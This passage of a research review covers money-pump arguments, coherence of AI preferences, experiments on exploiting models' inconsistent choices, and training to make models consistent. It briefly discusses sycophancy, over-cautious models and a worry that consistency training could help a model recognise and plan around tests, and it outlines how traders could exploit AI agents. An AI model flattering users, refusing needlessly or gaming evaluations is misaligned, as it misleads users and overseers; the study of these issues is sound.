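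This answer works better against the claim that an agent *must* follow the policy than against the claim that it *can*. An agent that reliably follows the policy keeps its money, whether or not rationality requires the policy. The pumps therefore show only that an agent with gaps in its preferences can't choose carelessly when those preferences leave a choice open, not that it must either fill the gaps or lose money. To avoid losses, it needs a plan or a record of what it has turned down. A language model that answers each question in a new conversation has no such record unless someone supplies it.

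It is also disputed whether the gaps last under the policy, since each refusal may rule out more options until the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences do lead an agent to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one.

Petersen compares this with a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, one can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay from the start. Petersen also proves that if an agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, some gaps always remain. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule may settle all the relevant choices at the outset. This matters for proposals to deliberately build AI systems with gaps, because those gaps need to affect what the system does.

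### Must advanced AI become coherent?

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised *expected utility*, that is, as if it gave each outcome a number and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Bales traces the idea to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Bales's reconstruction, agents that violate certain axioms can be exploited, and advanced AI will not be exploitable, so it will satisfy the axioms.

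Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. A third, *independence*, requires that a preference for A over B still hold when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. The fourth, *continuity*, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, but not if it is low enough.

Mathematicians have proved that any agent satisfying all four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that AI researchers often treat results like this as "coherence theorems". But the theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. The claim that an agent violating the axioms can be made to lose money comes only from the money-pump arguments, whose premises a real system may not satisfy.

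Bales points out that there is no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of a terrible outcome, but that isn't a certain loss. Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness. Thornley thinks no exploitation argument for it works for AI, while Bales suspects that one does, at least for modelling how AI will behave. He doesn't argue the point in detail.

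Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avove every possible exploitation. Avoiding money pumps may bring little benefit, because a pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to trade and wants to exploit the agent. Anyone that determined could also use fraud or better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against either. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, even though they face strong competition.

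Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could spend on other improvements, such as its knowledge of finance. A system with a cycle might prefer not to have a coherent successor, because any successor without the cycle must drop or reverse at least one of the system's preferences. If the system prefers the chair to the lamp, for example, it would not choose to build a successor that would pay to swap the chair for the lamp.

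Satisfying the axioms can also require too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, which shows that for a large class of utility functions no practical method can find choices that both maximise the function and satisfy the axioms. An agent that satisfies the axioms must give up even approximately good results by its original utility function, which it could achieve by violating them. Bales accepts that this is a real drawback but doesn't think it decisive, since a system could use a simpler picture of the world or be only approximately coherent.

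Even full coherence would reveal little about what an AI system would do. The apple, banana and carrot example shows that any behaviour fits some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this to argue that coherence doesn't imply pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. For example, a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

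Grace replies that the creature isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a suitable utility function for it, since its actual motives might still conflict. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. If it cares about money and gym access, it has a reason to change. Its developers have a similar reason to fix it, and its competitors may benefit if it stays the same.

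Grace thinks coherence arguments show that agents have an incentive to become coherent, not that they inevitably will. She doesn't claim to know how strong the incentive is, and points out that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. Bales similarly expects AI systems to move closer to coherence than they otherwise would, mainly in situations that they encounter often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

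If this pressure comes from losses, it should affect cycles and gaps differently. A system that trades often and keeps a strict cycle must keep either losing money or overriding its own preferences. A system with gaps can avoid the losses by keeping track of what it has refused, so the threat of a money pump gives it much less reason to fill them.

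## Whether a model's inconsistent choices can be exploited in practice

In most of the experiments described so far, a model stated which outcome it preferred and nothing further happened. When a model buys, sells or negotiates for someone, its choices affect that person's finances. Buchanan and Foster warn that if those choices form a cycle, the other party to the deal can exploit it to take wealth from that person.

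No published experiment seems to have put a language model through a series of paid swaps and measured its losses. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps from models' intransitive orderings in 2025. But a money pump built from recorded choices only shows which trades to offer, and the model would still have to accept them one after another. Experiments that put models into asset markets, such as *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), compare models' trading with people's and don't test whether intransitive preferences can be exploited.

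### What a trader would need

A trader can exploit a model's inconsistent choices only if the model has the authority to trade, chooses in real trades as it does in questionnaires, and is willing to pay. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that an agent can prefer A to B without preferring A minus a dollar to B, and that the same may be true for any payment, however small. A trader can charge a model a fraction of a cent, but then needs a great many trades to earn anything. And if a model wavers only between nearly equal options, as Buchanan and Foster believe, even a small fee may lead it to refuse the trade.

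The trader also has to know which swaps to offer and in what order. A commercial model is easier to exploit than a person in this respect, because anyone can privately ask it thousands of questions and then try the swaps its answers suggest on every business that uses the same model. To learn a person's preferences, the trader has to deal with that person. However, each business's own instructions may change the model's choices.

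Finally, nothing must interrupt the series of trades. A model that sees the whole history might notice that it owned the lamp three trades ago and then revise its preferences, but a model that receives each offer in a new conversation can't notice this. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) used preference cycles to measure the pressure to revise preferences in two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that GPT-4, the more capable of the two, was more inclined to change its preferences on reflection.

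*Real-world examples of money-pumping?* offers some guesses about why people rarely fall victim to money pumps: the conditions are too specific, the gain per trade is too small, or people recognise the trick and walk away. The first two would also protect models, but a model with no record of its earlier trades can't recognise the trick.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best evidence of a pattern that a trader could exploit comes from *preference reversals*, in which someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often do this with gambles, choosing the safer of two but putting a higher price on the riskier one.

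A preregistered 2026 experiment looked for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with one likely but modest prize and one unlikely but larger prize, and eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. Each model chose the gamble it preferred and gave a selling price for each of the two, in a separate call for each answer and with no memory between calls. The experiment used three wordings of each question and the lowest and highest reasoning settings, with ten answers for every combination, for a total of 25,920 calls.

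Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree:

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model picks the safer gamble nine times in ten but prices it higher only four times in ten, and the two are independent, its choices and prices disagree at a rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

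| Main question format | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses safer, prices riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses riskier, prices safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least disagreement the answers allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A model that answered at random would have a total of 50 per cent, so the total alone is not very informative. The imbalance between the first two rows is more informative, since random answers would split evenly between them. The last row is the gap between c and v, which does not depend on how the choices and prices are paired. This gap is somewhat inflated, because with only ten answers per question, even a model that chose and priced at random would show a gap of about 16 points.

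Reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. It seems to have reduced random variation more than the underlying pattern. The difference between the last two rows shrank from 14.2 points to 3.6, so better matching could remove almost none of the disagreement that remained at the highest setting. The models rarely made errors on the control pairs, which suggests that they could compare gambles well enough when probability and prize didn't favor different options.

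A common explanation for the human pattern is that people focus on the probabilities when they choose and on the amounts of money when they are asked for a price. The same may be true of models, or they may have learned the human answers from the many published accounts of this effect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A trader could try to profit from a model that chooses an 80 per cent chance of $10 over a 25 per cent chance of $32, but values the first gamble at $8 and the second at $9. Suppose the model starts with the riskier gamble and $20.

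| Trade | Model then has |
|---|---|
| Swap the riskier gamble for the safer one | Safer gamble and $20 |
| Sell the safer gamble for $8 | $28 |
| Buy the riskier gamble for $9 | Riskier gamble and $19 |

The model ends up with the gamble it started with and a dollar less. This doesn't require a preference cycle in the model's forced choices, because the trader alternates between two kinds of question. The third trade is doubtful because the experiment asked only for selling prices, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If models do too, the trader's margin may disappear.

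Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the goods. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how much money models would accept on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience. Switching the prompt from English to another language almost always raised the amount, sometimes by a factor of up to a hundred. A buyer could therefore usually pay such a model less for the same concession by writing in English.

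### From stated preferences to behaviour

Inconsistencies in a model's stated preferences matter only if those preferences bear on what it does. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five frontier models and 72 potential donation recipients. They first had the models compare every pair of recipients and, separately, rank 36 of them at once. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

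When a simulated user asked in a new conversation which of two recipients to donate to, the models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, but the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

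Slama and colleagues also tested whether these preferences affected performance by telling the models that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. On a reading test, two models did better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On tasks that required several steps and the use of tools, the team found no effect in any model. They caution that this part of the study, which compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, could have missed a small one.

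In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman looked harder for an effect of preferences on effort. They told each of seven models that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three model judges, who didn't see the outcome, then compared the writing from the two conditions.

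| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to try hard against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models were not already writing as well as they could. In the last, harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt made the writing worse, which makes it less likely that the models ignored the outcome or realized the story was made up. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a model is motivated to bring about what it chooses.

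That conclusion is more relevant to fears about hidden goals than to money pumps. A trader only needs the model to say "yes" when offered the lamp for a dollar, even if the model wouldn't work to get it. Answering that offer is much more like giving donation advice than like writing a better essay.

Some evidence suggests that models' answers are an especially weak guide to their behavior when money is involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict how the models would play the last round of several games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The most consistent mismatch between predictions and behavior concerned the model's own payoff. A trader who planned a money pump from questionnaire answers might therefore misjudge how the model treats the fee.

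### What an agent loses with and without a cycle

Even if somebody ran the trades and the model lost money, the losses wouldn't show that it had cyclic preferences, because an agent with no preference among the items would lose money too. Suppose a trader makes an agent 30 offers to swap the item it holds for the next one in a cycle from lamp to chair to rug and back to lamp. Each swap has a fee of one cent, which is too small to affect the agent's choices. An agent that has no preference among the three items and accepts each offer half the time will pay 15 cents on average. An agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers each new item to the last and acts on that preference 60 per cent of the time, will pay 18 cents on average.

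The difference is too small to detect in a single run, because the agent without a cycle pays at least 18 fees about 18 per cent of the time. Other agents without a cycle also lose money.

| Agent | Accepts the three swaps | Fees in 30 offers | Fees if the circle runs backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, answers at random | 50%, 50%, 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Cycle, followed 60% of the time | 60%, 60%, 60% | 18 | 12 |
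| One ranking, followed 80% of the time | 80%, 80%, 20% | about 12 | about 8 |
| Always picks the option listed first | 100%, 100%, 100% | 30 | 30 |

The agent in the third row ranks the items without a cycle but sometimes makes mistakes. It accepts each of the two swaps for a higher-ranked item after an average of 1.25 offers, and the one swap for a lower-ranked item after an average of five. On average, it therefore completes the circle of swaps once every 7.5 offers, or four times in all, and pays three fees each time.

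The agent that loses the most in the table has no preferences and picks whichever option is listed first, so the trader lists the swap first in every offer. This agent is easier to exploit than the one with a preference cycle. Option-order effects are also far better documented in models than stable cycles are, so a trader would be wise to try exploiting them first.

Testing whether a cycle caused the losses requires looking at each swap separately rather than at the total loss. In a majority cycle, the agent accepts each of the three swaps more than half the time when the order of the options is balanced. An agent with a noisy ranking does not meet this condition because it usually refuses one of the swaps, and an agent that picks the first option no longer meets it once the order is balanced.

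### Measuring the loss

The amount of money a model loses is also hard to interpret, because the trader can raise the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes this point about *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If someone's stated probabilities permit a Dutch book, multiplying every stake by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand, so the loss has to be measured against something.

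Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the guaranteed profit a trader could make from a model's inconsistent probabilities, per dollar staked. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40 per cent for one range, 38.33 per cent for the next range, and 81.67 per cent for the two together. A trader who bought the two separate bets at those prices and sold the combined one would gain 3.34 cents on three one-dollar bets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold.

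These inconsistencies are in the models' beliefs, not their preferences, and nobody bet against the models. Andrews and Sarkar treat the profit only as a measure of incoherence. Still, their work is the closest thing to an estimate of how much money someone could make by exploiting language models.

For preferences, the equivalent is the *money pump index*, which the economist Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011. It applies to choices from a budget. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, defines it for a cycle of m choices as

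[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ],

where xₖ is the basket that the shopper chose at prices pₖ, and p·x is what a basket costs.

The model that bought apples and loaves, described earlier, spent $10 on each of two occasions when the other basket would have cost $8. Its first choice implies that it would pay at least $2 to swap the second basket for the first, and its second choice implies that it would pay at least $2 to swap back. A trader who charged $2 for each swap would collect $4. The model spent $20 in total, so the index is 0.2.

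In that example the money pump index is 0.2, which is also how far the efficiency index fell short of 1. In the other apples-and-loaves example, the efficiency index was 1 although the choices were inconsistent. The model first spent $10 when the other basket also cost $10, then spent $18 when the first basket would have cost $15. The money pump index detects this inconsistency and measures it as a share of total spending, (0 + 3)/(10 + 18), or about 0.11.

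A longer set of choices usually contains many cycles, and the standard summary is the average index over all cycles that violate the consistency condition. Finding them all is hard because twenty-five choices allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader instead samples small sets of cycles from which all the others can be built, and estimates the average in seconds.

Applied to a language model that shops from a budget, the index would measure the share of spending at risk instead of counting contradictions, which is closer to what the model's owner cares about. Because the index averages only over cycles that exist, a model with one severe contradiction can score worse than a model with a hundred mild ones, so reports should also give the number of cycles. Random choices also produce a positive index. Finally, the index describes what a trader could earn if the model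 would pay what its choices imply, but nobody has yet tested whether it would.

### Logs, limits and retraining

The software around a model can stop a pump without changing the model. It can use a *transaction log*, which records what the agent has held and how much money it had at the time, to refuse any trade that would return the agent to an earlier holding with less money. In the three-swap example, this blocks the last swap, so the agent still pays two fees but the trader can't start another round. An agent with preferential gaps also needs a record like this to avoid settling for less than it has refused.

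A rule against paying to return to an earlier option is crude, because it would stop someone who paid to fly to Paris from paying to fly home. The rule also works only if the model recognises an earlier option when a trader offers it again under a different description.

A *spending limit* caps an agent's losses without anyone having to detect their cause. With a limit of five fees, every agent in the table above loses at most five fees. But the limit also blocks good purchases, and a trader who returns after it resets can start collecting fees again.

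Another check is to offer the model each trade twice, once with the options in each order, and trade only if it accepts both times. If the two answers are independent, this check affects the agents in the table very differently.

| Agent | Fees in 30 offers, asked once | Fees when both answers must be "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the option listed first | 30 | 0 |
| No preference, answers at random | 15 | 7.5 |
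| Cycle, followed 60% of the time | 18 | 10.8 |
| Cycle, followed every time | 30 | 30 |

The log is the better defence against a firm cycle. Preference reversals, in which the model chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other, need a different remedy. The software can ask the model to price each option once, store the prices, and use them for both choosing and trading. This prevents reversals, though the stored prices may still be bad.

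Retraining is meant to change the model's choices themselves. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a language model alongside a small trader network. The trader learns to find combinations of bets that guarantee it a profit from the model's quoted probabilities, and the model learns to keep that profit low while still doing its ordinary tasks. When the model is in use, a separate check also searches near each answer for bets that would guarantee the model a loss, and the model declines to answer if the check finds one.

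For a model that trades in a known set of goods, the log and the limit are the obvious safeguards to try first. They need few resources, their owner can see exactly what they block, and they work even against patterns that no one has discovered. Retraining is more useful when there is no record of trades to check, as when a model advises thousands of separate users who each make one decision. No single user completes a cycle of choices, so a log would detect nothing, but a business that knew how the order of the options affects the model's advice could still profit from every user.

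## Training that makes models more consistent

Retraining can change a model's inconsistent choices, while a transaction log or a spending limit only works around them. Some training methods give the model a cleaner ranking to learn from. Others teach it to ignore details that shouldn't affect its answer, such as the user's opinion, but these can leave a preference cycle intact.

### Training on comparisons that fit a ranking

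Models learn to compare answers partly from people's comparisons, which often conflict. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, put the usual agreement between annotators at 60 to 80 per cent, and suspect that models pick up some of their own inconsistency from such data. Their early method, REPAIR, cleans up the comparisons before the model trains on them. It gives each answer the score

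(wins − losses) / comparisons,

ranks the answers by score, and writes a new comparison for every pair whose order the ranking settles.

Suppose annotators have compared four summaries of a text, A, B, C and D. They preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. They also preferred A to D and D to C.

| Summary | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
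| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |

REPAIR ranks A first, B and D tied for second, and C last. In the new data, A beats the other three, and B and D both beat C. The annotators preferred C to A, but the model now learns the opposite.

The ranking can't always resolve a cycle. If the annotators had compared only A, B and C, all three scores would be zero and REPAIR would write no comparisons. Liu and colleagues also tried Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts the scores after each comparison in turn. Elo does rank the three summaries, but the order depends on which comparison it processes first. If all three start with the same rating and A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, C finishes narrowly first and A last. Starting the same sequence with B's win over C puts A first and B last.

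To test REPAIR, the team used human comparisons of summaries. These were already fairly consistent, with no cycle in 98.4 per cent of randomly chosen sets of five summaries, so the team reversed a tenth of the training labels at random. This lowered the share of sets without a cycle to 87.6 per cent. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on three versions of the data: the noisy labels, the repaired labels, and the repaired labels with added questions that asked which summary was worse.

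| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | "Better" and "worse" answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy labels | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired labels | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired labels and "worse" questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

If a model chose at random, about 12 per cent of sets of five would have no cycle. Ordinary training on the noisy labels accounts for about three quarters of the improvement on this measure. The repair adds 3.5 percentage points but doesn't improve agreement with people.

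REPAIR also doubled the amount of training data, which could have helped by itself. In a separate comparison, the team cut the repaired data back to the original size. The share of sets without a cycle still rose, from 92.4 to 96.3 per cent, but agreement with people fell from 71.3 to 69.1 per cent. The test used 200 cases, so a drop of that size could be due to chance.

The last column of the table shows that the repair can be narrow. A model trained only on "which is better?" became no more consistent when asked "which is worse?", although the answer to one implies the answer to the other. To improve on the second question, it had to be trained on that question too.

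Consistency is useful in practice when a program sorts items by asking a model to compare them, because sorting algorithms skip comparisons whose results should follow from earlier ones by transitivity. Liu and colleagues tested this on search results, using rankings from GPT-3.5 as the reference. The correlation between the sorted list and the reference was 0.19 for the untrained model, 0.58 after training on noisy labels and 0.61 after training on repaired ones, so here too most of the improvement came without repairing the labels.

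Random label-flipping is also the noise REPAIR should handle best, because the labels still come from one correct ranking, with occasional mistakes. Real annotators may disagree because their tastes differ. REPAIR would then average their tastes into a ranking that perhaps none of them holds, and the trained model would be more consistent than the people it learned from.

### Filtering a judge's training data

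Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a small model judge on the verdicts of a larger one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, without passing on the larger judge's cycles. In *ELSPR*, they removed conflicting verdicts instead of rewriting them.

Qwen2.5-Max compared answers from 14 AI systems, seeing each pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the team recorded a tie. ELSPR then finds *tangled groups*, in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any answer to any other. Within each group, it ranks the answers by number of wins and keeps only the verdicts that match that ranking.

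In the paper's example, answer E beats all the others, so ELSPR keeps its four verdicts. The verdicts among the other four answers are intransitive, with two wins each for B and D and one each for A and C. ELSPR keeps the three verdicts in which B or D beats A or C. It discards C's win over B, which contradicts the ranking by wins, and the two verdicts between answers with equal wins. In the real data, ELSPR kept about 80 per cent of the verdicts.

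Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the unfiltered and filtered verdicts, then tested it on answers from seven other systems.

| Judge | Answers in tangled groups | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, which supplied the verdicts | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on all the verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Before any training, about 81 per cent of the small model's answers were in tangled groups. Removing a fifth of the verdicts at random made little difference, so the improvement from filtering doesn't simply come from using less data.

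These high percentages are not directly comparable with the cycle rates of other judges, because they measure something different. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers in a consistent order, except that it prefers the last to the first. A chain of preferences then leads from every answer to every other, so all seven belong to one tangled group and the score is 100 per cent, even though only five of the 35 triples are cyclic. Ties can also create a tangled group without any cycle of strict preferences.

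Filtering raised agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points, on a test of about 650 questions. The filtered judge is much more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max but agrees with people slightly less often. Qwen2.5-Max, the larger model, is still the better judge for a developer who wants accurate verdicts.

### Penalties for choices that no utility function fits

REPAIR and ELSPR need a collection of comparisons to clean. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the model's own choices in made-up problems instead. The method is based on checks from Afriat's theorem and similar theorems. A developer can measure how badly a model fails these checks and use the result as a training penalty, without anyone labeling the right answers.

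For choices from a budget, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index. It is zero if and only if a utility function fits the choices, as long as the prices create no exact ties.

The model in the earlier example spends $10 on apples at $2 and loaves at $1, then another $10 after the two prices are swapped. The table compares its contradictory choices, in the top row, with three alternatives.

| First basket | Second basket | Cost of the rejected basket | Penalty |
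|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apples, 2 loaves | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8, then $8 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 apples, 3 loaves | 3 apples, 3.5 loaves | $9.50, then $9.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 3 loaves | $11, then $11 | 0 |
| 10 loaves | 5 loaves | $5, then $20 | 0 |

The penalty shrinks as the model buys less of whichever good is more expensive, which gives training a direction to follow. It reaches zero before the third row and stays there. A model that never buys apples also gets zero, so a developer can't use the penalty to decide which shopper the model should become.

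Andrews describes a similar penalty for choices under uncertainty, based on whether one set of beliefs and one utility function for money can explain everything the model buys. Suppose some tickets pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and others pay $1 if it doesn't. Rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets $1, and a model with $10 buys four rain tickets and two dry ones. If it is risk-averse or risk-neutral, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, because otherwise it would not pay double for tickets that pay out when it already has more money. Later, both tickets cost $1, and the model spends $20 on eight rain tickets and twelve dry ones. Under the same assumption, it must now consider dry weather at least as likely as rain.

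These purchases pass the ordinary budget test, because the model could not have afforded the second basket the first time, but they fail the stricter test. Andrews measures how badly they fail by counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction e. The contradiction depends on 4 being more than 2 and 12 being more than 8. It disappears once e is 2/3 or less, because two thirds of 12 is only 8. The penalty is therefore 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

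The developer has to decide which choices must be consistent with each other. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since a cautious retiree and a young investor need not choose alike. Within a batch, the developer can also describe the same problem in several ways, so that choices that change with the wording (framing effects) add to the penalty.

Nobody seems to have trained a language model with these penalties. Andrews reports no experiment and knows of no test of language models that uses the stricter condition. The closest evidence comes from related work the paper cites. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards for accurate forecasts, and its probabilities became harder to exploit even though the rewards didn't target consistency. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a model for time-series data on artificial purchases that satisfied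 the budget test, and it became better at predicting what real consumers bought. These results make the proposal plausible, but they don't show whether a language model would learn a usable set of preferences or just a trick for solving shopping problems.

### Penalising contradictions directly

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should optimise self-consistency much more widely. Training normally scores each answer separately, and they think this hides many faults. For example, a model may tell one user that an essay is strong and another that the same essay is weak. Each answer may sound sensible, and only someone who compares them can see that the model is repeating each user's opinion.

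They propose a function φ that scores a group of related answers, for example 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises

ordinary objective + λ × average φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Another language model can do the scoring. Pres and colleagues think this is practical because spotting a contradiction is usually easier than writing a good answer, and because the same training procedure would work for many kinds of inconsistency.

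Preference cycles fit this scheme easily. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it answers each question in a new conversation, it produces a cycle with probability

pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r).

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the cycle rate is 44 per cent. Lowering p, q or r by one percentage point cuts it by 0.4, 0.5 or 0.7 points respectively. Training against cycles therefore pushes hardest on the weakest preference, C over A, and reversing that preference leaves the ranking A, B, C. That seems a reasonable repair, because it overrules the model's least firm choice.

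If all three probabilities are 0.8, however, the pressure on each is the same. Reversing any one choice removes the cycle, and the three possible reversals give three different rankings. Incidental details of training, such as the order of the examples, would decide which ranking the model ends up with. A user would see clear and stable preferences and could not tell that the ranking was an accident.

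A model could also avoid cycles by ranking all options alphabetically. Pres and colleagues recognise this general problem, giving the example of a model that avoids contradictions by being uselessly cautious. They recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. This should rule out the silliest solutions, but it won't determine how the model ranks A, B and C if all three rankings are equally helpful.

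They also concede that too much consistency could make a model rigid in tasks that need flexibility, and that nobody yet knows how much is too much. They worry, too, that strong pressure to behave alike everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and plan around them. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to check. That depends on training the descriptions as well as the behaviour, and a penalty on cycles alone wouldn't train the descriptions.

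### Choosing the ranking

A developer who doesn't want to leave a model's ranking of outcomes to chance has to supply one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility control*. They had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and vote on pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to match the pattern of votes. The training reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to comparisons outside the training data.

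This experiment changed what the model preferred, which is a different aim from making its preferences coherent. The two aims can conflict. If an assembly's majority votes form a cycle, a model that copies them faithfully will have cyclic preferences too.

The result is useful evidence that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target. It is weaker evidence about the target itself, since a language model's guess at how citizens would vote may be wrong. Using a real assembly would solve that problem, but somebody would still have to decide whose votes count and what to do when the majorities conflict. Other researchers want to train models to have preferential gaps for safety reasons, and a complete ranking would be the wrong target for that purpose.

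### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Consistency training, in the narrow sense, tries to stop irrelevant details from changing a model's answer, without dictating how the model should rank the options. Most of the work concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. When the user's opinion carries no useful information, sycophancy is a kind of framing effect, because the question is the same with or without the opinion.

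*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train models to be more consistent. Both start with pairs of prompts, such as a multiple-choice question and the same question with a wrong answer suggested by the user.

*Output-level training*, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer the clean question, without the user's suggestion, and then trains it to give the same answer when the suggestion is present. *Activation-level training* uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It records that activity while the model reads the clean question, then trains the model to have nearly the same activity at the matching words when the suggestion is present.

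Both methods reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemma and Gemini models without lowering their scores on the MMLU exam. Activation-level training tended to reduce sycophancy more. Output-level training raised exam scores more, by about two standard errors in two of the models. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant facts may help a model focus on relevant ones.

Training on old answers instead of the model's own current ones was worse in every model except the smallest, where it tied with output-level training on sycophancy. The team thinks old answers can pull a model back towards weaker abilities.

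Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, take this idea further. Output-level training normally uses answers that the model wrote before training began, and Han and colleagues found that models tended to memorise their wording. In the *on-policy* version, the model writes a new answer to the biased prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, then scores every token of that answer:

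δ = log P(token, trained model, biased prompt) − log P(token, frozen copy, clean prompt).

Training gives the model feedback on the mistakes it currently makes. For example, if the user has suggested answer C, the trained model might give "C" a probability of 0.6 while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. Then δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, δ is zero and the token needs no correction.

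The team tested three models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 6,000 pairs of exam questions that were not in the training data. Before this training, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 11.2 per cent after ordinary output-level training and 8.1 per cent after the on-policy version. On-policy training also did less damage to general performance. Ordinary training cut GPT-OSS 20B's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 percentage points, while the on-policy version kept them within about seven points of the original.

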